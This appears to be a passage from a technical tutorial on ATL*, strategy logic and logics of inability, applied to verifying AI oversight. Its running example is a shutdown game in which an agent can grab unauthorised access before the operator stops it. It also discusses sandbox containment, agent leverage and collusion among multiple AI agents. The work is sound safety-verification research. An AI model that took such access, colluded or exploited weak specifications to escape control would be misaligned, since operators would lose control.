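Translating the objective into an automaton takes the most computation. For an LTL objective of length n, a nondeterministic automaton has to track which parts of the formula must still come true. There can be about 2ⁿ combinations of these parts, which is the first exponential. A deterministic automaton has to track every combination that the nondeterministic one might have reached, so its states are built from sets of combinations. The number of states can grow to about 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is more than four billion for n = 5, ignoring all constants.

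The size of the game matters much less. Alur and colleagues show that checking a fixed formula takes time polynomial in the size of the game. However, Schewe cautions in *ATL\* Satisfiability is 2EXPTIME-Complete* that the degree of the polynomial in known algorithms is exponential in the length of the formula.

Alur and colleagues prove that ATL* model checking is 2EXPTIME-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems solvable in doubly exponential time. The lower bound comes from program synthesis, which was already known to be 2EXPTIME-hard. The input to the synthesis problem is an LTL formula ψ about the signals that a system receives and sends, and the question is whether any program can satisfy ψ whatever signals arrive. Alur and colleagues build a game in which the environment and the system take turns to freely set the truth values of all propositions. A suitable program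 exists exactly if ⟨⟨system⟩⟩ψ is true at some state of this game, so an ATL* checker also solves the synthesis problem. The game can have a fixed size, so the problem is hard because of the formula alone. No algorithm can avoid the doubly exponential worst case, and this result doesn't rest on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP.

Neither opponents nor combined objectives cause this cost on their own, as a comparison based on Schewe's summary makes clear:

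| | On some run or on every run | What a coalition can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| One temporal operator at a time | CTL: polynomial time | ATL: polynomial time |
| Any LTL objective | CTL*: polynomial memory | ATL*: doubly exponential time |

CTL* escapes the second exponential because it asks about single runs, for which a nondeterministic automaton is enough.

Engineers can avoid the worst case by restricting the objective. Newman and Plummer mention GR(1), a well-known restriction that allows objectives of the form "if these conditions all recur for ever, then those conditions all recur for ever". Synthesis for such objectives takes polynomial time.

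### Why strategies now need memory

In the budget game with refills, the agent can force F a ∧ F b by buying *a* first and *b* second. A memoryless strategy cannot do this, because it makes the same move at every visit to t0. Laroussinie uses the same kind of objective to show that memoryless strategies, which suffice for ATL, are not enough for ATL*.

The parity game shows how much memory the agent needs. *Lasso Games* (2026) notes that parity games are positionally determined, which means that from each position one side has a memoryless winning strategy. But a position includes the state of the automaton, so a strategy that is memoryless in the parity game may need memory in the original game. For F a ∧ F b, the automaton records which goals the run has already reached. The agent's strategy is to buy *a* at t0 if it has reached neither, and *b* if it has reached only *a*.

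Finite memory is therefore always enough on a finite game. Alur and colleagues observe that a finite-memory strategy can be built as a finite-state controller that runs alongside the system. The controller may be very large, though, because its memory can be as big as the automaton.

Newman and Plummer prove that a coalition doesn't need memory for GFψ ∧ FGθ, which means that ψ happens infinitely often and θ holds at every step from some point on. But it may need memory for GF a ∧ GF b, as the agent does in the refill game, where it has to keep switching between the two purchases. Newman and Plummer also show that if a class of objectives never requires memory and is closed under "and", "or" and "not", it cannot contain any non-trivial objective that is unaffected by changes to a finite beginning of a run, such as GF a. For fragments of ATL* that never require memory, model checking is in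 PSPACE, since a checker can test the LTL objective against each memoryless strategy in turn.

A modeller can also fix a bound on the memory that strategies may use. *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (2013) finds that such a bound reduces the complexity of model checking to that of memoryless strategies, whereas allowing any finite amount of memory is as hard as perfect recall in the cases it considers. But the bound changes what the formula means. If the checker reports that an agent cannot force a bad outcome, the result covers only strategies within the bound, and an agent with more memory may still succeed.

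### Objectives for bounded episodes

For tasks that end, the modeller can use the finite-trace version of ATL* and mark some states as final. The objective then applies to finite runs that end in one of those states. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli check this version with a simpler method. They translate the objective into an ordinary finite automaton, which accepts or rejects a run according to the automaton's state when the run ends. A position in the product of the game and the automaton is unsafe if its game state is final and its automaton state is not accepting. The checker then finds the positions from which the coalition can avoid unsafe positions forever, using the same shrinking procedure that ATL uses for G.

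The worst case remains 2EXPTIME-complete, because the translation into a deterministic finite automaton can still be doubly exponential. In practice these automata are often far smaller, and the paper's tool runs much faster on finite traces.

Moving to finite runs also changes what formulas mean. GF p and FG p are both true exactly when p is true in the last state, and G(request → F a) is true exactly when no request is still open at the end of the run. An objective about indefinite service thus becomes one about the final state, and a modeller who reuses a formula from the infinite version may not notice.

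If a coalition can keep the run from ever reaching a final state, it never enters an unsafe position, so the checker would report that the coalition can enforce F done even if it never does the task. A step counter that forces every run to end prevents this. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli include one in their cybersecurity example, where two defenders with a shared budget protect five servers during an attack of fixed length.

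A bounded episode is a fair model of an agent's task if the task has a real deadline and nothing that matters happens afterwards. Examples are a board game and a coding task in a sandbox that the operator deletes at the end. A bounded episode is a poor model if the agent can leave something behind, such as a stolen password or a process that keeps running. Suppose an agent does its task as intended and takes extra access in the last step. In the finite model, ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F done is true and the episode is over, but the operator's loss of control would appear only in later states, which the model omits. For an agent that runs continuously, or carries its access from one task to the next, the infinite model is safer, even though it is harder to check.

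## Strategy logic

ATL* has no names for strategies, so the rest of a formula cannot refer to the strategy chosen in ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ. All players choose their strategies again at each further ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩. Suppose we want to know whether an operator has a single strategy that lets an agent choose between keeping *p* true for ever and keeping *q* true for ever. The formula ⟨⟨agent, operator⟩⟩G p ∧ ⟨⟨agent, operator⟩⟩G q is too weak, because the operator could use one strategy for *p* and a different one for *q*.

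Strategy logic solves this problem with variables that stand for strategies. Let x be a strategy for the operator, and let y and z be strategies for the agent:

∃x(∃y (G p)(x, y) ∧ ∃z (G q)(x, z))

The same x occurs in both halves, so the operator has to commit to one strategy. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman introduced this notation in *Strategy Logic* (2007). They point out that no ATL* formula is equivalent to this one, which follows from earlier results by Alur and colleagues.

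### Quantifiers and bindings

The 2007 version covers two players who take turns. Some variables stand for strategies of player 1 and others for strategies of player 2, and ψ(x, y) means that the LTL goal ψ holds when the players follow x and y. Two fixed strategies produce exactly one run, so an outcome set is unnecessary.

Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011), in *Reasoning About Strategies*, extended the language to simultaneous moves and any number of players. They also separated the choice of a strategy from the decision about who follows it. Their language, usually abbreviated to SL, adds three constructions to LTL:

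- ∃xφ: φ is true for at least one strategy x.
- ∀xφ: φ is true for every strategy x.
- (a, x)φ: φ is true when player a follows x. This construction is called a binding.

Mogavero and colleagues write the quantifiers as ⟨⟨x⟩⟩ and ⟦x⟧, but ∃ and ∀ are harder to confuse with coalitions.

To evaluate a formula, we keep track of which strategy each variable stands for and which strategy each player follows. A quantifier assigns a strategy to a variable. A binding then gives that strategy to a player, replacing any strategy the player had before. Once every player has a strategy, only one run is possible, and the temporal operators describe that run. A variable can also stand for a particular agent's policy.

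In the shutdown game, ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩(F done ∧ F off) becomes:

∃x∀y(operator, x)(agent, y)(F done ∧ F off)

*What Makes ATL∗ Decidable?*, by Mogavero, Murano and colleagues, gives a general way to express a coalition's ability in strategy logic, with one ∃ for each member of the coalition, then one ∀ for each other player, then a binding for every player. The ∀ quantifiers replace the outcome set, since every run in that set results from some choice of strategies by the other players.

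### What the variables add

Two players can share a strategy. Imagine two robots that approach each other in a corridor and collide if they pass on the same side. As a coalition they can avoid a collision, with one robot going north and the other south, so ⟨⟨robot 1, robot 2⟩⟩X ¬collision is true. If both robots run the same program, the right formula is:

∃x(robot 1, x)(robot 2, x)X ¬collision

This is false because both robots have seen the same history, so x gives them the same move. The same pattern applies to several copies of one AI model if they have the same information. ATL* always lets the members of a coalition choose different strategies. The 2007 version of strategy logic doesn't allow sharing either, because each variable belongs to one player.

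A formula can also limit the opponents to sensible behaviour. In the shutdown game, for example, the agent fails to enforce ¬access U done at s0 only because the operator may stop the system immediately. Chatterjee and colleagues give a pattern for assuming that the other player pursues a goal of its own. Applied to this game, it gives:

∃x∀y(∀z(agent, z)(operator, y)F done → (agent, x)(operator, y)(¬access U done))

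The part before the arrow is true if the operator's strategy y guarantees that the task gets done whatever the agent does. Any such strategy waits at s0, so the agent can work, and the whole formula is true.

### Nash equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of one strategy per player such that no player would do better by changing only its own strategy. In this setting a player's goal either succeeds or fails, so doing better means turning failure into success. If the agent's goal is ψ₁ and the operator's goal is ψ₂, Mogavero and colleagues would express the existence of an equilibrium as:

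∃x₁∃x₂(agent, x₁)(operator, x₂)((∃y(agent, y)ψ₁ → ψ₁) ∧ (∃y(operator, y)ψ₂ → ψ₂))

The binding (agent, y) switches the agent to strategy y while the operator keeps x₂. The first half means that if any agent strategy achieves ψ₁ against x₂, then x₁ already does. The second half is the same condition for the operator. A game with more players needs one such condition for each player.

Suppose that in the shutdown game the agent's goal is F done and the operator's goal is ¬access U done. The moves at s0 decide everything:

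| Agent | Operator | F done | ¬access U done | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| work | wait | yes | yes | yes |
| work | stop | no | no | no, the operator would gain by waiting |
| grab | wait | yes | no | yes |
| grab | stop | no | no | yes |

Three of the four combinations are equilibria, but only one meets both players' goals. When the agent grabs and the operator stops, both goals fail, and neither player can achieve its own goal by changing only its own strategy. The existence of an equilibrium therefore doesn't guarantee that the operator's goal is met. Adding ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂ inside the outer brackets restricts the formula to equilibria that meet both goals. We can also begin with ∀x₁∀x₂ to state that every equilibrium avoids a given outcome. The claim "the agent never gets access in any equilibrium" is false here, because *grab* with *wait* is an equilibrium in which the agent gets access.

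Some games have no equilibrium unless players can use chance. In matching pennies, the loser would have won by showing the other side of the coin. Mogavero and colleagues make the same point about rock-paper-scissors, and note that their formula covers only strategies that don't use chance.

They also show how to express finer distinctions between equilibria. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two accomplices repeatedly, and each accomplice wants to stay free forever. Both staying silent forever is an equilibrium, but a fragile one, because either accomplice could testify and send the other to jail while staying free itself. A second formula, for what they call a stability profile, excludes such cases.

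Chatterjee and colleagues showed that ATL* can express the existence of a Nash equilibrium for two players who take turns, if we treat each combination of met and unmet goals separately. For example, if the players' goals are ψ₁ and ψ₂, an equilibrium in which both goals fail exists exactly when each player can prevent the other's goal, which is written ⟨⟨1⟩⟩¬ψ₂ ∧ ⟨⟨2⟩⟩¬ψ₁. Their general translation into ATL* can make a formula doubly exponentially longer. According to Mogavero and colleagues, ATL* cannot express the existence of an equilibrium for any number of players who move simultaneously.

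### Changing strategy midway

A binding inside a temporal operator makes a player switch strategies during the run. Suppose an operator supervises an agent closely at first and may relax later:

∃x∃y∃z(agent, z)(operator, x)(G ¬access ∧ F(operator, y)F access)

In words, the agent has a strategy z that never leads to access while the operator keeps to x, but there is a point at which access would follow if the operator switched to y. This is true at s0 of the shutdown game if z is to grab, x is to stop and y is to wait, with the switch at the start.

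The agent keeps strategy z throughout. ATL* cannot express replacing one player's strategy while the others keep theirs, because a second ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩ would also let the agent choose a new strategy. In the 2007 version of strategy logic, a player cannot switch strategies unless the other player does too.

The definition also has to specify what a new strategy remembers. For Mogavero and colleagues, a strategy takes account of everything that has happened since its quantifier, including steps before the player adopted it. Alternatively, a strategy could start with an empty memory when the player adopts it. Both options can make sense, but Gardy, Bouyer and Markey (2017) note in *Dependences in Strategy Logic* that model checking is decidable only for the one Mogavero and colleagues chose.

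### The order of the quantifiers

Matching pennies, where player 1 wants the coins to match, shows why the order matters.

- ∃x∀y(1, x)(2, y)X match is false, because player 1 has to commit first.
- ∀y∃x(1, x)(2, y)X match is true, because x may depend on y, so player 1 can copy player 2.

ATL can express both, the first as ⟨⟨1⟩⟩X match and the second as ⟦2⟧X match. But a single coalition formula in ATL or ATL* allows only one change between ∃ and ∀, whereas strategy logic allows any number.

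Mogavero and colleagues illustrate the difference with an escape from Alcatraz. A prisoner cannot see what the guards are doing, but an accomplice in a helicopter can:

∃x∀y∃z(prisoner, x)(guards, y)(accomplice, z)F free

If the prisoner and the accomplice formed an ordinary coalition, both would have to commit before the guards, but here only the prisoner does. To prove that longer alternations add expressive power, Mogavero and colleagues construct two three-player games that satisfy the same ATL* formulas, but only one of them satisfies a certain formula that begins ∀x∃y∀z.

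### Replies that depend on moves nobody makes

In a formula that begins ∀y∃z, the strategy z may depend on the whole of strategy y. A strategy specifies a move for every history, including histories that never occur, so z can depend on moves that nobody makes.

We can see the effect in a game adapted from one by Gardy and colleagues. A router sends a request either to the agent or to the operator, and whoever receives it answers yes or no. The operator should give the answer that the agent would have given. If (y, z, a) is short for (agent, y)(operator, z)(router, a), the requirement is:

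∀y∃z∃a∃b((y, z, a)X agent-asked ∧ (y, z, b)X operator-asked ∧ ((y, z, a)F yes ↔ (y, z, b)F yes))

The formula compares a run in which the request goes to the agent with one in which it goes to the operator, and it requires the two answers to agree. It is true because, for any y, the operator's strategy z can copy y's answer. Putting ∃z before ∀y makes the formula false, since an answer fixed in advance cannot match both an agent that would say yes and one that would say no.

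But the operator cannot carry out the reply during play. When the request goes to the operator, the agent never answers, and nothing in the history shows what it would have answered. The operator would need a complete description of the agent's strategy beforehand, such as a copy of its program to run on the same request. Changing the timing doesn't help in the router game, though it would in matching pennies, where player 1 could move a moment later because the reply depends on a move that player 2 actually makes.

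This matters for oversight. A true formula of the form "for every agent strategy there is an operator reply" doesn't show that the operator has a usable way to respond. Gardy and colleagues compare three rules for what a reply may depend on:

- In the classic semantics, it may depend on everything in the strategies quantified before it.
- In the elementary semantics, which Mogavero and colleagues introduced, the move after a given history may depend only on what those earlier strategies do along that history.
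- In the timeline semantics, it may also depend on what every ∀-quantified strategy did at earlier steps of that history, even if its quantifier comes later in the formula.

Gardy and colleagues consider the timeline semantics the most relevant, because players in a real system base their decisions on what they have observed.

The router formula is false under both restricted rules, as we would want, but so is its negation. The negation requires a single agent strategy that no operator answer can match, but none exists, because the operator might always happen to give the same answer. Under these rules, then, when a checker finds a formula false, we cannot conclude that its negation is true. Gardy and colleagues therefore don't allow formulas inside other formulas, since it would be unclear what a negated subformula means.

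### Model checking with tree automata

The possible histories of a game form an infinite tree. A strategy gives a move for each history, so we can record it by writing a move at every node, and record several strategies by writing one move for each of them at every node. Chatterjee and colleagues check formulas using tree automata, which read these labelled trees and accept or reject them. For each part of a formula, they build an automaton that accepts exactly the trees whose strategies make that part true.

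The checker starts with the goals. For (F done)(x, y), the automaton follows the one run that x and y determine and checks whether the task gets done. As in ATL* checking, translating the goal can already cause one exponential blowup. Adding "and" or "not" causes very little further growth.

Handling a quantifier can make the automaton exponentially larger. The automaton for ∃xφ reads trees that no longer contain the moves of x, so it has to guess those moves. The automaton for φ may send several copies of itself into the same part of the tree, and these copies could guess different moves for x at the same node. To prevent this, the checker first converts the automaton for φ into one that doesn't send several copies into the same part of the tree, and this conversion causes the growth. The checker treats ∀xφ as ¬∃x¬φ.

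Consecutive quantifiers of the same kind need only one conversion, but each change between ∃ and ∀ can add another exponential. After the checker has processed all the quantifiers, no moves are left on the tree, and it only has to test whether the final automaton accepts the tree of the game.

For a formula with d changes of quantifier, the time can grow like a tower of d + 1 exponentials in the length of the formula. Starting from 2, a tower of three exponentials is 65,536, and a tower of four has almost 20,000 digits. Since a formula can have any number of changes, no tower of fixed height bounds the time for all formulas. Problems like this are called non-elementary.

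A better algorithm would not avoid the high complexity of checking strategy logic formulas. Mogavero and colleagues prove that checking formulas with k switches between existential and universal quantifiers is k-EXPSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with memory bounded by a tower of k exponentials. Their proof uses a game with one player and two states, with *p* true in only one of them. The player chooses the next state at each step, so following a strategy produces an infinite sequence of true and false values for *p*. Quantifying over strategies therefore amounts to quantifying over such sequences, and researchers already knew that formulas that do this are very hard to decide. The difficulty comes from the formula, and arises even without an opponent or a large model.

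The size of the game is a much smaller problem. The running time of the algorithm by Chatterjee and colleagues could also be d-fold exponential in the size of the game, but Mogavero and colleagues reduced this to polynomial time.

Many useful formulas also avoid the tall towers of exponentials. A subformula that uses no strategy from outside counts as a single proposition, so its quantifiers don't add to the formula's number of changes between ∃ and ∀. Even a deeply nested ATL* formula therefore has at most one change. So does the Nash formula, because all its ∃ quantifiers can come first and all its ∀ quantifiers second. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that model checking formulas with one change is 2EXPTIME-complete in two-player, turn-based games, as it is for ATL*.

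All of this assumes that we already have a game to check. The problem of whether some game makes a given formula true is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it for every formula (Mogavero, Murano and colleagues, 2017, *Reasoning about Strategies*).

### Fragments

Mogavero and colleagues looked for cheaper parts of the language by restricting how formulas use goals. A goal consists of a binding for every player and a temporal formula. They define three fragments:

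- In SL[1G], each block of quantifiers applies to a single goal.
- In SL[BG], a block can apply to several goals joined by "and", "or" and "not".
- In SL[NG], goals can also occur inside the temporal formulas of other goals and use the same variables.

| Language | Example | Model checking |
|---|---|---|
| ATL* | The operator can enforce F done ∧ F off | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| SL[1G] | The escape from Alcatraz | 2EXPTIME-complete |
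| SL[BG] | Nash equilibrium, the router formula | non-elementary |
| SL[NG] and full SL | Switching strategy midway (full SL) | non-elementary |

SL[1G] allows any order of quantifiers and lets players share strategies, yet its computational complexity is no higher than that of ATL*, because a single goal involves a single run. Mogavero and colleagues prove that if suitable replies exist for an SL[1G] formula, some of them satisfy the elementary rule. After each history, such a reply depends only on what the earlier strategies do along that history, so the problem in the router game cannot arise.

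The checker can therefore replace a choice between whole strategies with a choice between moves at each step. Gardy and colleagues describe a game in which the players announce their moves each round in the order of the quantifiers. For the Alcatraz formula, the prisoner moves first, then the guards, then the accomplice. Combining these rounds with a deterministic automaton for the goal gives a parity game like the one for ATL*. More changes of quantifier make each round longer but don't add exponentials. The total time therefore grows doubly exponentially as the formula gets longer, but only polynomially as the game gets larger.

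A formula with two goals may describe two runs that begin the same way and then diverge. The right move in one run can then depend on a move in the other, as in the router game, so choosing moves step by step is no longer enough.

Mogavero and colleagues could place the complexity of model checking SL[BG] only between 2EXPTIME and non-elementary. *Weighted Strategy Logic with Boolean Goals Over One-Counter Games* (Bouyer, Gardy and Markey, 2015) proves that it is non-elementary, even on ordinary finite games.

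Two years later, Gardy and colleagues found a way to keep the lower complexity for some combinations of goals. Under the timeline semantics, model checking is 2EXPTIME-complete for a fragment called SL[EG], and a formula in it is false exactly when its negation is true. The fragment includes goals joined only by "and" and goals joined only by "or". Gardy and colleagues also corrected an earlier claim that the classic and elementary semantics always agree on such formulas.

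SL[EG] limits which patterns of success and failure a formula may accept. Whenever two accepted patterns have their results exchanged for some of the goals, at least one of the two new patterns must also be accepted. "At least one goal succeeds" meets this requirement. "Both goals succeed or both fail", the condition on the answers in the router game, doesn't, because exchanging one result between its two accepted patterns leaves exactly one success in each. The Nash formula doesn't meet the requirement either, so the result for SL[EG] doesn't cover it.

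In *Strategy Logic with Simple Goals* (2019), Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues restricted the goals. Their fragment allows any order of quantifiers but, like ATL, only one temporal operator per goal, and model checking takes polynomial time. An equivalence that Mogavero and colleagues give for SL[1G] helps explain why: after the first step of a run, all players can choose their strategies again, in the same order, without affecting whether the formula is true. A checker can therefore grow or shrink a set of states as it does for ATL, using a version of the controllable predecessor in which the players move in the order of the quantifiers. The Alcatraz formula belongs to this fragment because its only temporal operator is a single F. The tools MCMAS-SL[1G] and MCMAS-SLK check more expressive versions of strategy logic.

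## Stating that an agent has or lacks power

An ATL formula describes what a coalition can do about one goal. We can describe all of a coalition's power over the next step by listing every set of states that it can force the next state to be in. This list is the coalition's effectivity. A set X is on coalition A's list at state q exactly when q belongs to the controllable predecessor CPre(A, X).

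### The sets a coalition can force

At s0 of the shutdown game, the next state is s1, s2 or s4. The smallest sets that each coalition can force there are:

| Coalition | Smallest sets |
|---|---|
| Nobody | {s1, s2, s4} |
| Agent | {s1, s4} by working, {s2, s4} by grabbing |
| Operator | {s1, s2} by waiting, {s4} by stopping |
| Both | {s1}, {s2}, {s4} |

Each list also includes every set that contains a listed set. For example, the operator can force {s2, s4} because stopping leads to s4. Both of the agent's sets contain s4, so at s0 the operator can force everything the agent can, but the agent cannot force {s4}. The operator therefore has more power over the next step, which we can show without counting or weighing outcomes.

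Wang (2026), in *Beyond Ability*, gives five conditions that these lists satisfy in every game:

- No coalition can force the empty set.
- Every coalition can force the set of all states.
- Monotonicity: a coalition that can force X can force every set that contains X.
- Superadditivity: if two coalitions without a common member can force X and Y, then together they can force the overlap of X and Y.
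- All players together can force X unless the next state is certain to be outside X.

Superadditivity explains the last row of the table. The agent can force {s1, s4} and the operator can force {s1, s2}, so together they can force {s1}, which neither can force alone. Superadditivity also implies that a coalition never loses power when it gains members. If A can force X, the remaining players cannot force the next state to be outside X, since no state is both in X and outside it.

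Conversely, any lists that satisfy the conditions come from some one-step game. Jamroga gives a version of this theorem with a sixth condition, that if all players together can force X, they can force some single state in X. In a finite game, the sixth condition follows from the other five.

### Four statuses

For a single statement φ about the next state, we can ask whether a coalition can force φ and whether it can force ¬φ. Wang gives a name to each combination of answers:

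| Can force φ | Can force ¬φ | Status | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | full control | A dictator decides whether φ holds |
| yes | no | positive determination | One of several monitors that can each trigger an emergency shutdown |
| no | yes | adverse determination | A board member who can veto a motion but cannot pass it alone |
| no | no | full inability | A player in matching pennies, where φ means that the coins match |

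The formula ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xφ holds in both of the last two rows, so it does not distinguish a player with a veto from one who can enforce neither φ nor ¬φ. Full inability means ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xφ ∧ ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩X¬φ, which a model checker can decide with two ordinary checks.

At s0 of the shutdown game, the statuses are:

| Statement about the next state | Agent | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| off | full inability | full control |
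| access | adverse determination | adverse determination |
| done | adverse determination | adverse determination |

The operator fully controls *off* because stopping makes it true and waiting makes it false. The agent cannot force either value. But it can rule out *access* by working, and it can rule out *done* by grabbing because the task is not yet done at s2.

If one coalition has full control over φ, everyone outside it is fully unable to settle φ. The converse holds in determined games such as the shutdown game, but it fails in matching pennies, where both players are fully unable to settle φ and neither has full control.

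Wang suggests extending the scheme to long-run goals by asking whether a coalition can enforce a temporal goal or its negation. For F off, whose negation is G ¬off, the operator has full control at s0 and the agent is fully unable, as for the next step.

### Should a contained agent be fully unable?

Wang applies the scheme to AI containment. If a designer requires only that an AI system in a sandbox cannot force a breach, the system might still be able to guarantee that no breach occurs, and Wang argues that it could use this ability as leverage. A robust sandbox may therefore need to prevent the system from forcing critical facts either way.

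This requirement suits *off*, which we want the operator to be able to decide either way, but not *access*. The agent fails it at s0 merely because it can refrain from taking access. Since the game is determined, leaving the agent unable to settle *access* either way would let the operator settle it both ways, including by making the agent take access, which no designer would want.

Deleting one of the agent's moves makes the problem clearer. If the designer deletes *grab*, the agent can never take access, but it still fails the requirement because it can trivially force ¬access. If the designer deletes *work* instead, the agent can only grab, and the outcome depends on whether the operator waits or stops. The agent is then fully unable to settle *access*, so it passes, even though it takes access whenever the operator waits.

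Wang warns that full inability doesn't guarantee safety, and recommends combining it with requirements about what trusted supervisors can enforce. The game without *work* could also meet such a requirement, since the operator can prevent access by stopping. To reject this game, we would also have to require that the system can be useful, for example with ⟨⟨agent, operator⟩⟩(¬access U done), which is false in this game.

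The leverage argument is strongest when only the agent can guarantee safety. Suppose an operator guards one of two servers, and an agent can attack either server or neither. A breach happens if the agent attacks the unguarded server. The agent cannot force a breach, because the operator may guard the server it attacks, and the operator cannot rule one out, because the agent may attack the other server. Only the agent can guarantee no breach, by attacking neither server, so it has something to bargain with.

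Even here, full inability is the wrong requirement. If the agent lost its option to attack neither server, it would be fully unable to settle whether there is a breach, but a breach would still be possible. The formula ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩X ¬breach addresses the problem more directly by requiring that the operator be able to prevent a breach on its own. It also implies that the agent cannot force one. In a determined game, the two conditions are equivalent, so an agent that cannot force a breach is never the only player able to prevent one.

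The agent may still affect what the operator has to give up to prevent access. At s0 the operator can prevent access on its own, but doing so means giving up the task unless the agent cooperates.

### Subtracting what is inevitable

At s2 the system stays on no matter what anyone does, so every coalition can trivially force ¬off. Wang's scheme therefore assigns every coalition, even the empty one, adverse determination over *off*, although no one can influence whether the system is off.

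We can correct for this by subtracting what the empty coalition can force:

⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xφ ∧ ¬⟨⟨∅⟩⟩Xφ

This means that A can force φ and that φ is not inevitable. At s2, it is false for every coalition when φ is ¬off. At s0, it is true for the operator whether φ is *off* or ¬off. The same correction works for long-run goals, with F or G in place of X, and requires one extra check.

The idea comes from stit logic, which philosophers developed to analyse statements of the form "agent i sees to it that φ". Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced it in the late 1980s. Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007), in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories*, compare two versions:

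- In Chellas stit, written [i]φ, agent i sees to it that φ if φ holds on every run compatible with i's current choice.
- In deliberative stit, φ must also not be settled already. The definition is [i]φ ∧ ¬□φ, where □φ means that φ holds on every run from the present moment.

Stit describes the choice an agent actually makes, while ATL describes the choices available to it. We can move from stit to ATL by asking whether agent i deliberately sees to it that φ on some run from the current moment. Whether φ is settled is the same for every run from that moment, so the answer is yes exactly when i has a choice that guarantees φ and φ is not settled. For statements about the next state, this condition is the corrected ATL formula with A = {i}.

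Jamroga notes that most versions of stit accept the principle that no agent brings about what is inevitable. Wang uses a similar condition in a result about dummy players. An agent is a dummy with respect to φ if adding it to a coalition never changes whether the coalition can force φ. Wang proves that an agent that is a dummy with respect to both φ and ¬φ is fully unable to settle φ, provided that the empty coalition can force neither. Without this condition, the agent at s2 would be a counterexample, since it is a dummy with respect to *off* and ¬off but can "force" ¬off.

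Subtracting inevitable outcomes breaks monotonicity. At s1, ¬access is inevitable at the next step, but the operator can choose whether to switch the system off. The corrected formula is therefore true of the operator for "off and ¬access" but false for ¬access alone. A modeller who tests only the combined statement might wrongly conclude that the operator has some power over access.

The correction doesn't solve the problem of refraining either. At s0, ¬access is not inevitable, because *grab* with *wait* leads to access. The agent's ability to rule out access is therefore still a power in the corrected sense, and it still counts against the agent under Wang's requirement. The correction does help once the designer deletes *grab*, because ¬access is then inevitable and no one has any power over access in the corrected sense.

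Even with the correction, we cannot tell who is to blame for an outcome. In Belnap and Perloff's original version of stit, an agent sees to it that φ if it guaranteed φ by an earlier choice, made when φ was not yet settled. Suppose that the agent grabs at s0, the operator waits, and play reaches s3. The agent did not see to it that it has access, because the operator could have chosen to stop, so grabbing did not guarantee access. Only the agent and the operator together saw to it. Many people would still hold the agent responsible.

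### Two readings of "the agent cannot get access"

The formula ¬⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F access is true at s0. It means that for every strategy of the agent, some behaviour of the operator prevents access, which is weaker than a safety guarantee. Wang (2026) stresses in *A Logic of Inability* that this behaviour may depend on what the agent chooses.

In the shutdown game, the operator can prevent access whatever the agent chooses, because it can stop the system at s0. This guarantee is still weak, because the operator might not do so. If the operator waits, even just to see the agent's move first, and the agent grabs, the agent gets access, because stopping has no effect at s2.

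On a stronger reading, "cannot" means that access is impossible whatever anyone does. Wang shows that if the coalition of all players is unable to bring about φ, then ¬φ is inevitable. So this reading can be written as ¬⟨⟨agent, operator⟩⟩F access, or equivalently ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬access. The designer may also want the operator to keep an ability, which is a separate requirement.

| Formula | Meaning | At s0 | At s0 without *grab* |
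|---|---|---|---|
| ¬⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F access | The agent has no strategy that is sure to get access | true | true |
| ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩G ¬access | The operator can prevent access | true | true |
| ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off | The operator can never lose the off switch | false | true |
| ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬access | The agent never gets access | false | true |

The first two formulas do not distinguish the original game from the one without *grab*, although only the second game is safe.

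Jamroga's formulas for a voting system show how easily a specification can end up with the weaker reading. The requirement that the system cannot reveal how a voter voted becomes:

¬⟨⟨system⟩⟩F revealed

Here *revealed* means that the system has revealed the vote. If the system publishes every vote cast but the voter may stay at home, the formula is true, because the system cannot force the voter to cast a vote that it could reveal. A designer who wants secrecy for those who do vote should use ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬revealed.

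Requiring the operator to keep an ability is often a good compromise. Jamroga uses this pattern for people whom robots are rescuing from a burning building. Once a person is outside, that person must be able to stay safe from then on:

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(outside → ⟨⟨person⟩⟩G safe)

Requiring that the operator never lose the off switch is weaker than banning access. If stopping also worked at s2 and s3, the operator would never lose the off switch, even though the agent could still get access. The operator might then fail to use the switch, but it could see what the agent does before deciding.

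We can also ask whether the agent and the operator can cooperate without the operator having to trust the agent. Enqvist and Goranko introduce a modality that assigns a goal to each coalition. The formula is true if all players have a joint strategy in which each coalition's part guarantees its goal, even if everyone else deviates. Suppose the two players' shared goal is ¬access U done and the operator's own goal is F off. The formula is then false at s0, for the same reason that the operator cannot enforce F done ∧ F off, but it is true without *grab*.

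### Inability of groups and combinations

Two agents that are each unable to force φ may be able to force it together, so checking each agent separately does not show that a group is unable to force φ. Wang's earlier paper shows that if a coalition is unable to force φ, so is every smaller coalition within it. A designer who runs several AI agents therefore has to check the largest group that might collude.

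An agent that cannot force "it reads at least one secret file" cannot force "it reads all of them" either, but proving that it cannot force the second goal doesn't prove that it cannot force the first. The designer should also check the disjunction of the bad outcomes, not just each outcome separately, because an agent may be able to force "backup A or backup B is lost" without being able to force the loss of either particular backup.

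In *Beyond Ability*, Wang proposes a measure of resistance to collusion. A system is k-robust with respect to φ if every coalition of at most k players is fully unable to settle φ. Suppose five AI agents vote on whether to release a file, and a majority decides. Any three agents can force or block the release, but no two can, so the system is 2-robust.

If the release requires a unanimous vote, all five agents are needed to force it, but any one of them can block it, so the system is not even 1-robust. The stricter rule is therefore less robust under Wang's measure, because blocking a release counts as power just as forcing one does. If only the release is dangerous, the designer should count how many agents are needed to force it, which is three under majority voting and five under unanimity. The count should also leave out trusted players, such as the operator in the shutdown game, who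 can settle *off* alone at s0, as the designer wants.

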